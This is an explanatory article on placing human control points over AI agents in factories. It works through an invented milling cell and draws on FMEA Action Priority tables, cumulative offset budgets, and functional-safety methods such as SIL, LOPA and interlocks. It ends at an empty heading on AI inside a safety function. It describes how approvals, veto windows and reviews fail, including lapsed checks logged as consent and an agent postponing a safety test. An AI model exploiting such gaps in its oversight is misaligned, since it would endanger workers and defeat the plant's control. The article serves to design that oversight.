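# Risk-based human control points for AI agents in manufacturing

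## AI agents in factories and the points where people check them

A human control point is a defined place in a workflow where a person can approve, change, stop or reverse an action that software has chosen. Factories need these points because AI agents now propose or carry out machine adjustments, production schedules, maintenance orders and purchases. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps through tools, such as a database query, a purchasing form or a request to change a machine setting. A plant that uses an agent has to decide which actions a person should check beforehand, which can go ahead and be checked later, and how much output it will give up for the checking. A risk-based approach has people check the actions that are likely to be wrong or would be expensive if they were.

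### What an agent adds to ordinary automation

Most factory automation runs on fixed logic. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the computer inside most production machines, reads its sensors, runs the same program many times a second and switches motors and valves accordingly. If the spindle of a milling machine overheats, the controller stops it, in the same way every time. The program has no response to situations the programmer did not foresee. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, calls such a system an automaton and contrasts it with an autonomous system, which interprets its situation while running and adjusts its behaviour to reach a goal.

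People sometimes use the word "agent" loosely for any chatbot with access to company documents. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) defines industrial agents more strictly, which excludes software that only writes text. Under its definition, an industrial agent acts autonomously to meet its design objectives and relies on a foundation model (a large AI model trained on broad data) to interpret the context, make decisions, and select and execute actions.

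*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop of stages: the agent establishes the state of the equipment, splits its objective into subtasks, compares candidate actions, acts through a tool, and then checks the outcome against the objective. A failed request or an odd response from a machine can make it replan. Because the underlying models are probabilistic, the same objective may produce different steps on different days. An engineer can test a controller's program before it goes live, but an agent's next sequence of steps does not exist until the agent generates it, so some of the checking has to happen during production.

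### From a worn bearing to a new schedule

In an invented machining cell, with invented figures throughout, four computer-controlled milling machines cut pump housings for an assembly line over two eight-hour shifts, each with one supervisor. On Tuesday morning, the vibration sensor on machine 3 registers a new peak. Damage to each part of a rolling bearing produces vibration at a characteristic frequency, so the peak can help identify the fault. The system in *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (2025) writes these frequencies out as text, and a language model then classifies the fault (inner race, outer race, rolling element or cage) and its severity. Google's Gemini model uses the result to produce immediate actions, an inspection checklist, a parts list and a timeline. The agent in the invented cell concludes that the outer race is wearing and that someone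 should replace the bearing within the week.

Older monitoring software would raise an alarm at this point and leave the rest to people. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the relevant knowledge is scattered across business software, production software, machine data and maintenance logs, which makes the remaining work laborious. An agent can query all of these itself. It looks up earlier repairs to the spindle, finds no spare bearing in stock, identifies a qualified technician and writes a work order for Thursday's late shift. According to *Agentic Maintenance*, an article on the trade site IIoT World, this cuts two weeks of coordination to about 30 seconds, though that figure covers only the paperwork and the repair itself takes as long as before.

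The agent can also group jobs. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes software that lets a planner ask which open repairs on a machine would fit into the next maintenance window. In the invented cell, the agent adds a leaking coolant seal to Thursday's list, which already includes the bearing. It then orders the bearing by express delivery. Because machine 3 will be down for six hours, the agent moves 90 housings to machine 2 and postpones a less urgent order to Friday. Ren, Wang and colleagues describe the same handover between two agents, in which a maintenance agent reports a machine as unavailable and a manufacturing agent revises its schedule.

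The work order, the purchase and the new schedule all rest on one diagnosis. If the agent misread the signal and the vibration came from an unbalanced tool holder, all three actions are wrong, though each follows sensibly from the one before. According to Ren, Wang and colleagues, one of the main weaknesses of current agents is that they struggle to track how later stages depend on earlier ones, and local errors spread. This affects where to put a control point. A technician who checks the diagnosis protects every action based on it. The error is harder to spot for a supervisor who sees only the new schedule, because the schedule is a reasonable response to a repair that the machine does not need.

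### The layers of a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from physical equipment up to business software. The lower levels make up operational technology, the computers and controllers that monitor and drive that equipment.

| Level | What it contains | Part in the invented bearing case |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Vibration sensor on the spindle |
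| 1: controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Program that runs the spindle and stops it if it overheats |
| 2: supervision of a line or cell | Operator screens; supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software | Vibration trend and alarm on the cell's screen |
| 3: production management | Manufacturing execution system (MES), which releases and tracks jobs; stores of process data | Revised schedule |
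| 4 and 5: business systems | Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software for stock, purchasing and finance | Stock check and bearing order |

Accounts differ on where AI belongs in this stack. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote guidance with partners from five other countries on AI in operational technology. They place predictive models, such as anomaly detectors, at levels 0 to 3, and language models and agents at levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the equipment below. Ren, Wang and colleagues put agents closer to the machines, where they dispatch schedules through the MES and send requests to equipment.

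Much of the difference disappears once we distinguish where an agent runs from how far down its requests travel. An agent can run on a server at level 3 or above and still request a lower spindle speed. The request then passes through the machine's controller, which keeps its own limits and safety functions. Safety functions are interlocks and similar devices that bring the machine to a safe state independently of the agent. One technical reason to keep agents out of level 1 itself is that control loops need a response within a fixed time, and *Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) notes that agents are slow and their delays are poorly bounded. Practice is also at an early stage, since most of the 88 systems that Henkel and colleagues surveyed were prototypes.

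The level of an action gives a rough indication of how bad an error could be, since a planner can often cancel a document, while a cutting tool that hits a fixture does damage immediately. There are exceptions, however, as a purchase order for the wrong castings can cost more than a slightly wrong feed rate.

### Four kinds of control point

Control points differ mainly in when the person acts, and the timing fixes both the delay and what the person can still prevent.

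With **approval before the action**, the agent prepares the action and the system holds it until someone's approval is on record. If the reviewer catches a wrong action, only the time spent on the review is lost. Most of the delay is waiting. In the invented cell, the supervisor needs three minutes to read a proposal but returns to the screen only every 40 minutes, so a proposal waits an average of 20 minutes before anyone opens it. Maldeniya (2026), in *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems*, advises plants to track approval time and the causes of delay. If nobody answers, the action isn't taken, which is a poor default when a bearing is getting worse by the hour.

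A **veto window** reverses that default. The system announces the action and carries it out after a set time, for example 15 minutes, unless someone objects. This limits the delay, and a person who looks in time can prevent as much as under prior approval. But the system treats a lack of response as consent. A supervisor who checks the screen every 40 minutes will see fewer than four in ten announcements before the window closes, and the log will show the rest as unopposed. A window only works if it is longer than the time between checks, or if an alert reaches someone who is free to respond.

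Under **supervision with a stop button**, the agent acts at once while a person watches. This adds no delay, but the person can prevent only the part of the action that has not yet happened. It suits slow actions, such as a schedule change that takes effect over a whole shift, but not a purchase order that is sent within a second. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution where AI directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Stopping an action can also cause problems, since a schedule change halted midway may leave half the castings beside the wrong machine.

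**Review afterwards** also adds no delay and cannot prevent the original action, but it can undo whatever is still reversible, such as an order that the supplier has not shipped, and prevent repeats. A wrong tool setting that spoils one housing will spoil the next 90 if nobody checks. Staff also learn from these reviews how often the agent is wrong when no one intervenes.

One workflow can use several of these. The hypothetical cell might require approval for the diagnosis, allow a veto on the new schedule and have people review small parts orders at the end of the week. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) treats the form of involvement as one of four design decisions, alongside the conditions that trigger it, the person responsible and the channel that carries the request. The last two are easy to neglect, but an approval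 request emailed to a supervisor who spends the shift on the floor causes a long delay.

Scales for dividing control between people and machines are much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-step scale of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. At one step in between, the computer chooses an action and the person has time to stop it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied such levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Under this model, a plant could fully automate the reading of vibration data and still have a technician decide whether to stop a machine.

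### Agents that act and agents that advise

All four kinds of control point assume an agent that acts, but many factory systems only advise. Cheng and Cheng, drawing on work by Natarajan and colleagues, call a system "AI-in-the-loop" if a person makes every decision and the AI supplies analysis or recommendations. They use "human-in-the-loop" only for systems in which the AI drives the process and people step in selectively. The danger with an advisory system is that people may misuse its output, for example by misreading it or relying on it too much, while an agent that acts may take the wrong action itself.

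An agent that needs approval for every action can look just like one that only gives advice, since in both cases nothing happens until a person agrees. But a person acting on advice still has to form a plan and enter it into the system, and may notice along the way that it makes no sense, while an approver is given a finished plan and can accept it by pressing a button. A plant should measure whether approvers catch errors, not assume they do because a name appears in the approval log.

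Plants often move in stages from agents that advise to agents that act. Maldeniya recommends starting with draft work orders and expanding automation only after validating the controls and risks. For systems that only make recommendations, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest feeding those recommendations into the plant's existing change management process. As an agent gains authority, the plant has to decide when the agent should escalate, that is, pass a decision to a person before acting. On the capability scale of Ren, Wang and colleagues, even agents that coordinate several production processes remain under human supervision for major failures, high-risk operations and anything outside their authorised range.

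### Too much review, too little review, and risk

Reviewing every action is cautious, but it takes up much of the supervisors' time. Say the agent in the invented cell takes 200 actions a day. At three minutes each, full review takes ten of the 16 hours that the two supervisors work between them. Every action, even an urgent one, also has to wait for review, and waiting can be costly. NVIDIA (2026), introducing a set of agents that investigate production problems, cites a Siemens estimate that unplanned downtime costs an average large plant in the surveyed sectors $253 million a year. Cheng and Cheng conclude that continuous human intervention would cancel the efficiency gains of automation. Full review may not even improve safety, since a supervisor is unlikely to read the 150th action of the day as closely as the first.

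If nobody reviews the hypothetical agent's 200 daily actions and 2% of them are wrong, four errors go through each day, or about 1,000 in a year of 250 working days. Error rates also vary between machines. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, a statistical model used two years of records to predict the next work order on two industrial chillers. Its prediction matched the actual next order 65.4% of the time on one chiller and 29.4% on the other. Applying the same review rule to both machines would mean checking one too much or the other too little.

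A plant needs a way to rank actions, and the usual measure is risk, which is the probability that an action is wrong multiplied by the consequence if it is. For most factory actions, the consequence is the money lost to scrap, downtime or late orders when a wrong action goes through. In the invented cell, a schedule change has a 5% chance of being wrong and would lose $200 if it were, so its risk is $10. The work order that stops machine 3 has a 2% chance of being wrong, but an unnecessary six-hour stop at $500 an hour would lose $3,000, so its risk is $60. A supervisor who ranked the two by probability alone would check the schedule change first.

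The $60 is an average, since each work order costs either nothing extra or $3,000. The average is a sound guide over hundreds of similar actions but a poor one for rare disasters. Plants do not use it to make decisions about injuries, because safety engineering and law settle those cases separately. For ordinary cases, Zhang outlines a factory in which people approve any action whose risk exceeds a set level and audit other decisions afterward. In the hypothetical cell, three minutes of a supervisor's time costs the same on either action, but if the supervisor is equally good at spotting both errors, spending that time on the work order prevents six times as much expected loss.

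## Listing the agent's actions and rating their risk

Before a plant can rank an agent's actions by risk, it needs a list of everything the agent could do with its tools and permissions. A vendor's description of the agent is a poor starting point because it covers only what the agent is meant to do.

### From tools to actions

Each tool has a name and a set of arguments it accepts, so a first inventory takes little work. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists ten tools for agents that monitor ultrasonic welding, all of which only read data or load it for reading. An agent with these tools can do damage only through a person or system that acts on its answer.

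Tools that can write data need closer review. In the invented cell, the account the agent uses to order a EUR 12 seal might also let it change a supplier's bank details, though nobody intended that. Whoever draws up the list should check every account and remove any permissions the agent doesn't need. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) suggests a one-page "agent charter" that names the allowed and forbidden actions, the data sources, the human owner and the shutdown procedure.

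Two calls to the same software tool can be different actions and should be listed separately in the inventory. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes software that intercepts agents' tool calls, defines an action by its type, tool, parameters, exact content, session and time. On a milling machine, the parameters can matter most. For example, operators adjust the tool offset, a stored correction for a cutting tool's length or diameter, as the tool wears. An adjustment of 0.01 mm slightly changes the size of a bore, but an adjustment of 1 mm, sent through the same tool call, scraps the part or drives the cutter into the fixture.

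It is sensible to divide a range of sizes where the type of consequence changes. If the bores in the invented cell have a tolerance of ±0.05 mm, offsets up to 0.01 mm could form one class, larger offsets that might scrap a part a second, and offsets large enough to cause a collision a third. The risk also depends on which tool the offset applies to. A 0.01 mm error on a roughing tool does no harm, because a later cut removes that surface, but on a finishing tool it changes the final size. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends scoring each action before it runs, using factors that include the verb (read, write, delete, transfer), the resource it affects and whether the volume or arguments are unusual.

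Splitting actions into too many classes leaves too little data in each. A class with five actions a day and a 3% error rate takes about 67 working days, or three months, to produce ten errors, which is enough for only a rough estimate of the rate. Classes can also be too broad. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take* (2026) sorts whole AI systems into three tiers: advisory, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. The tiers help a company decide which systems need emergency shutdowns or audit trails. But the agent in the invented cell both makes small offset adjustments and changes cutting speeds on aerospace parts, and no single tier suits both actions.

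### The invented cell in figures

This section uses a fuller set of figures for the invented cell, in euros, instead of the earlier rough dollar amounts. The cell's four machines cut pump housings and some aerospace parts, and its agent takes 235 actions on an ordinary day, plus an occasional restart.

| Action (all figures invented) | Per day | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss per action | Expected loss per day |
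|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tool offset, up to 0.01 mm | 200 | 1% | EUR 400 | EUR 4 | EUR 800 |
| Job re-sequencing | 20 | 5% | EUR 1,500 | EUR 75 | EUR 1,500 |
| Spare-part order | 10 | 2% | EUR 300 | EUR 6 | EUR 60 |
| Feed or speed change on an aerospace part | 5 | 3% | EUR 20,000 | EUR 600 | EUR 3,000 |
| Restart after a guard trips | Occasional | Not estimated | Possible injury | Not calculated | Not calculated |

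If nobody checks the agent's actions, the cell loses an average of EUR 5,360 a day. Feed and speed changes account for 56% of that loss but only 2% of the actions. Offsets are 85% of the actions and account for 15% of the loss, so a supervisor who reviewed actions in order of arrival would spend most of the time on offsets. The calculation excludes restarts because they could injure someone.

### Six things to rate

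Few plants have figures like these when an agent starts work, so staff must first rate risks by judgement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy at that point and the chance of detecting the failure before it does harm. It describes its ratings as illustrative and unvalidated. For factory actions, six ratings cover most of what a reviewer needs to know.

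**Severity**, the size of the loss, should reflect whether the error spoils one part or every part until someone notices.

**Likelihood of error** is hard to guess from a model's reputation. Ajenifujah and colleagues asked six models questions such as which weld in a batch of eight showed the most tool wear. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 100%, although all six used the same monitoring software. In the failures the researchers traced, the software had returned correct values, but the agents had gathered or combined them badly. The weakest model, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, often loaded all eight welds at once, which left only the last one available to read. It then named the first weld on the list. When the researchers limited it to one tool call per turn, it answered 60 of 60 questions correctly, up from 25 of 60. The error rate therefore depends on the combination of model, tools and settings,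 and a plant should estimate it again when any of them changes.

**Chance of detection before harm** depends partly on how easy the error is to see. A missing quantity on a purchase order is obvious, but a wrong weld number looks just like the right one, and Ajenifujah and colleagues note that a technician would have no reason to question it.

**Reversibility** and **time until harm** determine which control points can work. A speed change, for example, affects the metal within seconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to classify about a million tool calls by agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file, while metal cut from a part can't be put back.

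**Novelty** is how far a case differs from those the agent has already handled. When it is high, the likelihood rating is little more than a guess, because the error rate was measured on other kinds of case. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) discusses drug manufacturing, where some actions have a default level of oversight. It proposes sending uncertain classifications to a person whatever the default, for example when the model has encountered few faults of that type. This is a research proposal without test results.

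### Why multiplying scores misleads

Manufacturers already rate failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team works through a product or process and lists how each step could fail, why, and with what result. For a tool offset in the invented cell, the cause might be an outdated measurement, the failure mode a wrong offset, and the effect an oversized bore and a scrapped housing. According to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, the method began in the US military in 1949 and reached the car industry through Ford in the 1970s.

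The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. Ten is the worst score on each scale, so a detection score of 10 means existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. Traditionally, the team then multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000 and starts with the failure that has the highest RPN.

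Barsalou compares two failures that both have an RPN of 120. The first could kill someone, but existing checks are very good at catching it (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2). No check would find the second, but customers would barely notice it (severity 2, occurrence 6, detection 10). A team that ranks failures by RPN alone would have no reason to deal with the dangerous one first.

Multiplying the scores can also put failures in the wrong order. *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a failure that threatens safety scores 9, 6 and 1, which multiply to 54, while a minor failure scores 3, 7 and 10, which multiply to 210. A team working down from the highest product would reach the minor failure long before the dangerous one.

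Wheeler (2011) argues in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that the trouble arises because the scores are ordinal. They put failures in order, but the distance from 3 to 4 need not equal the distance from 8 to 9. Multiplication only makes sense for quantities with even steps and a true zero. If the invented cell scored a EUR 400 loss as severity 4 and a EUR 20,000 loss as severity 8, multiplying the scores would make the second loss count twice as much as the first, although it is 50 times as large. Probabilities and euros do have even steps and a true zero, so they can be multiplied to give the expected losses in the cell's table, though the results are only as accurate as the estimates behind them.

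Wheeler instead proposes writing the scores side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first, and sorting by that code. This keeps dangerous failures at the top, but a slightly more severe failure always outranks a far more common one.

### The Action Priority tables

AIAG (2008), a North American car industry group, suggested in the fourth edition of its FMEA manual that teams should not rely mainly on the RPN. AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, dropped the RPN from the joint handbook they published in 2019. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) summarises the handbook's seven steps, which run from planning to documentation. In the fifth step, risk analysis, the team looks up an Action Priority of high, medium or low. SAE International (2021) also introduced the method in its own standard.

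The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. It separates the failures that the RPN confuses:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 54 | High |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 210 | Low |

The team must improve the controls for a high-priority failure or record why the existing ones are enough. The handbook recommends the same for medium priority and leaves the choice to the team for low priority. Barsalou simulated 10,000 random combinations of scores and found that 249 of the 3,199 rated high had an RPN below 100, a cutoff that some companies use. Real failures don't have random scores, so the proportion in a plant may differ, but a cutoff of this kind can miss serious failures.

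The tables also have weaknesses. Panyukov and colleagues point out that 62 of the 100 cells give a low rating. One of these cells covers failures with a severity of 9 or 10, which can be fatal, if they are rare and checks are likely to catch them. Published copies of the tables also differ. For severity 7–8, occurrence 6–7 and detection 1, Barsalou's version gives a high rating and Panyukov's gives a medium one, so a plant should work from the handbook itself.

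Action Priority ranks the need for better controls. It doesn't determine which actions a person should review, but it gives some indication of how much a review is worth. According to Quality Digest (2020), the handbook limits human inspection to a detection score of 6 at best. In Barsalou's version of the table, improving detection from the 7–10 band to 6 lowers the priority by at most one level, and for the most severe failures it does so only if they are already rare. Making the error physically impossible cuts occurrence to 1, which makes the priority low whatever the severity. The handbook's limit applies to inspecting parts, and a supervisor reading a proposed schedule may do better or worse than an inspector. Still, these scores suggest looking for a way to prevent an error before assigning someone to check for it.

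### Proceed, pause or escalate

Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, proposes three zones for turning these ratings into decisions. The agent **proceeds** with low-risk actions that match patterns it has carried out successfully many times, such as routine part reorders. It **pauses** on actions of moderate risk or novelty, records its reasoning and waits briefly for confirmation. It **escalates** when either risk or novelty is high, and a person reviews the action before anything happens on the floor. The higher of the two ratings determines the zone, so a low-risk action can still go to a person if the agent has never encountered the situation.

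Applied to the invented cell, the zones might start like this, until the plant can compare the expected loss of each action with the cost of reviewing it:

| Action in the invented cell | Detection before harm | Can staff undo it? | Time until harm | Novelty | Starting zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tool offset | Good: staff measure parts regularly | The setting, but not a part already cut | Minutes | Low | Proceed |
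| Job re-sequencing | Fair: a planner may notice | Until setup begins | Hours | Moderate | Pause |
| Spare-part order | Good: the storekeeper sees the order | Until the supplier ships | Days | Low | Proceed |
| Feed or speed change, aerospace part | Poor: damage may lie below the surface | No | Seconds | Moderate | Escalate |
| Restart after a guard trips | Poor | No | Immediate | Varies | Outside the scheme |

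Panigrahi is a co-founder of Grid Raster, which sells software to manufacturers, and gives no trial results for the scheme. The scheme has no figure for where low risk ends, so the cell's EUR 75 re-sequencings could reasonably fall into either of the first two zones. It also gives no measure of novelty, so the plant has to choose one. The plant could begin by counting how many times the log already contains the same action on the same machine and material. The record of success may also be too favourable, because a bad offset that nobody traced back to the agent will look like a success.

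The pause is the vaguest part because Panigrahi doesn't say how long it lasts or what happens if nobody responds. It is an approval step if the action then lapses, or a veto window if the action goes ahead. A five-minute veto window would be far too short for the invented cell's supervisor, who checks the screen every 40 minutes.

Panigrahi is more definite about who should fill these gaps, arguing that operations leaders should set and own the limits. Suppliers design for many customers, and IT departments look after uptime and security, but neither knows what an unnecessary escalation costs on a particular line.

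### Small steps that add up

Rating actions one at a time misses harm that builds up over many of them. In the oil and chemical industries, engineers call a similar problem creeping change. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) defines it as an accumulation of small, gradual, unplanned changes that amount to a significant one, and warns that ordinary risk assessments may not detect it. FMEA also misses this kind of harm because, as Barsalou notes, it doesn't consider failures that result from several events together.

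Suppose residue builds up on the measuring probe in the invented cell. The probe touches the wall of each bore too early, so every bore seems 0.01 mm smaller than the one before. Each time, the agent enlarges the next bore by 0.01 mm. Each correction is small, familiar and easy to reverse, and belongs in the proceed zone, but after six corrections the bores are 0.06 mm too large and outside the tolerance of ±0.05 mm.

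A cumulative budget solves this by limiting the total change an agent may make to one target before a person has to review the changes. With a budget of 0.04 mm per tool, the agent would escalate the fifth correction while the bores were still within tolerance.

Machine tool makers have long offered similar limits for human operators. CNC Training Centre's *Maximum Wear Offset Fanuc Parameter 5013 5014* (2022) explains two settings on Fanuc machine controllers. In its example, one limits any single change to a wear offset to 0.1 and the other limits the total offset to 0.3. The limit on single changes stops an apprentice from entering a number large enough to crash the machine. Reaching the total limit is a sign that someone should measure the tool again or throw it away. *Machining Parameters*, part of a manual for Mitsubishi controllers, lists the same pair of limits, but only for lathes.

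In the hypothetical cell, limits as wide as those in the Fanuc example would prevent a collision but not scrap, because the tolerance is much tighter than the limits. These limits apply to values that someone enters at the machine, so a plant should test whether they also stop values that an agent sends over the network.

A budget has to allow for legitimate changes. If a finishing tool normally wears by 0.08 mm over its life, a fixed budget of 0.04 mm would require a supervisor's review halfway through every tool's life. The plant could instead count only the difference between the total offset and the wear expected at that point. The budget should reset when someone fits a new tool. If it reset at midnight, the agent could add another 0.04 mm each day to an offset that was already wrong. Counting corrections also helps, because an agent that repeatedly adds and removes 0.01 mm has a net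 change of zero but is probably reacting to measurement noise.

Other actions need their own cumulative limits. If an agent re-sequences jobs six times and moves the same job back half a day each time, that job ends up three days late, though no single change looked serious. The cell could limit the total delay per job. For spare parts, it could limit total weekly spending with each supplier, so that ten orders of EUR 300 receive the same attention as one of EUR 3,000.

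## Decisions that safety engineering and law remove from the calculation

The table for the invented cell gives no expected loss for restarting a machine after a guard trips, though the plant could calculate one. If the plant valued a crushed hand at EUR 500,000 and guessed that one restart in 100,000 would crush a hand, the expected loss would be EUR 5 per restart. That is about the same as for a small tool offset, and would place restarts among the actions the agent carries out on its own.

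However, nobody could check the guess, because at 200 restarts a year the cell would average one injury in about 500 years. The company also benefits from the time saved, while the injury happens to whoever has a hand in the machine. Safety engineers do use probabilities, but they start from a frequency of harm that a company or regulator will tolerate, which is set without regard to the cost of a supervisor's three minutes. They then add protection until the estimated frequency falls below that limit.

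### Safety functions and integrity levels

Engineers call this work functional safety. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries, and ISO 13849 covers safety-related machine controls, including guard interlocks.

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites with major hazards, explains that an interlock blocks a dangerous control action whether it comes from an operator or from the control system. This works only if the interlock is sufficiently independent of the control system. If the two share a sensor, a power supply or a maintenance procedure, the designers have to consider whether one fault could disable both. In the invented cell, the interlock has to block a dangerous action even when the agent proposes it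 and the supervisor approves it.

The standards grade safety functions by how rarely they fail. IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels (SILs), and ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a to e.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed, for functions needed occasionally | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed often | Roughly matching performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
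| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | b or c |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | d |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | e |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | None |

HSE sets the boundary between occasional and frequent use at once a year. Operators open a milling machine's door many times a shift, so the hourly figures apply to its interlock.

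Engineers can defend such figures because they have failure data for the hardware and the program stays the same until someone reassesses it. Zhang contrasts this kind of validation with the verification of agents, which remains an open research problem. An agent outside the safety function can still affect it. HSE expects designers to allow for ordinary control systems whose failures place extra demands on a safety system. If the hypothetical agent requests restarts twice as often as operators used to, the interlock has to block dangerous ones more often.

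### How much credit an operator's response earns

Process engineers can use layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to quantify a person's reaction. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, reduces that frequency for each independent protection, and compares the result with the tolerable frequency. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) explains that the analyst can then convert the remaining gap into the failure probability that a safety system must achieve.

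Suppose the invented cell has a heated washer that cleans the housings with a flammable solvent. The heater sticks on once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a fatal fire once in 20,000 years. The protections together must therefore cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000. One of them is a high-temperature alarm that signals the supervisor to cut the power, and an automatic trip has to supply the rest of the reduction.

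HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action in one of every ten demands, so the response reduces risk by a factor of ten. It accepts a failure rate of one in 100 at best, and only where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps monitoring them. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires a plant that claims a factor above ten to manage the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system to IEC 61511. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave alarms no credit and others allowed a factor of up to 100.

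For the invented washer, that choice determines how good the automatic trip has to be:

| Credit for the alarm and the supervisor | Reduction the trip must supply | Highest failure probability allowed for the trip | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | SIL 3 |
| Factor of 10 | 200 | 1 in 200 | SIL 2 |
| Factor of 100 | 20 | 1 in 20 | SIL 1 |

It is hard to justify a claim that an alarm and the operator's response to it reduce risk by a factor of 100. That claim allows a total probability of failure of only 0.01. In a worked example from *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, the alarm hardware alone contributed 0.045, or 0.024 with safety-rated parts, which exceeds the limit even if the operator never makes a mistake.

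A plant must also meet certain conditions before it can claim the factor of ten. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) sets them out, starting with independence. If the washer's alarm reads the same temperature sensor as the heater's controller, a faulty sensor could both overheat the solvent and keep the alarm from sounding, and the supervisor's response would get no credit. Bridges also gives no credit to a person for correcting their own mistake, because the fatigue or missing knowledge that caused it is probably still there. A supervisor who approved an agent's wrong heater setting therefore can't also count as the protection against it.

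Another condition, according to Bridges, is that the operator finishes responding within half the time between the alarm and the accident. That allowance should exceed ten minutes for work out in the plant, or five for work done entirely from a control room. If the solvent in the invented washer takes 30 minutes to reach a dangerous temperature, the supervisor has 15. Someone who checks a screen every 40 minutes will usually be too late, so the washer needs a siren. The supervisors also need enough practice to bring the chance of failing to act in time below one in ten, which may mean one drill per person per alarm each year.

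Bridges, who runs a process safety consultancy, thinks many companies are too reluctant to rely on people. An operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, and instruments fail too. These are good reasons to add a trained operator response to the other protections, but even Bridges aims only for that response to fail less than one time in ten.

### Why an approval cannot replace an interlock

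A person's approval is much less reliable than an interlock. Suppose machine 3 in the invented cell needs 200 restarts a year, and somebody is still reaching into the machine at one in every 50 of the agent's restart requests, or four times a year. An approver who misses one in ten of these dangerous requests would allow a dangerous start every two and a half years. At HSE's best figure of one in 100, it would happen every 25 years. An interlock at performance level d has less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, or less than one every 250 years at the cell's 4,000 hours a year.

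The comparison makes a human approver look more reliable than they are, because HSE's figures describe a trained response to a clear alarm. For safety alarms, HSE cites guidance that the written response should be simple, obvious and the same every time. Judging an agent's proposal is a different task each time, and a supervisor at a screen may be unable to see inside the machine. Human approval therefore can't replace an interlock. A plant can require approval as well, but it shouldn't weaken the interlock because of it.

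Under ISO 13849, a person performs a manual reset using a separate device, placed outside the danger zone with a clear view into it. The reset must work only if all the safeguards are operating, and it must not start the machine. Starting requires a second, deliberate command. In the invented cell, the operator who opened the guard would close it, look inside, press reset and then press start. The agent could tell the operator which job was interrupted and prepare the program, but its account would have no permission to reset or start the machine. Because the agent can't request a restart, the restart needs no threshold or approval queue.

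The plant should also remove actions that weaken a safety function without moving anything. Bypassing a guard switch or raising a trip's temperature setting are obvious cases. Postponing an inspection is less obvious, because it looks like ordinary scheduling. HSE points out that where a safety system has little ability to detect its own faults, its integrity depends critically on how often someone tests it. For a simple trip with hidden faults, the average probability of failure is roughly

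failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If the washer's trip develops such faults at a rate of 0.01 a year and staff test it annually, its average probability of failing on demand is 0.005, or 1 in 200. That just meets the target when the supervisor is credited with a tenfold risk reduction. If the agent postpones the test by a year to free a technician, the probability doubles to 1 in 100 and the trip no longer meets its target. The maintenance system should lock the test dates so that the agent can't change them.

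### AI inside a safety function

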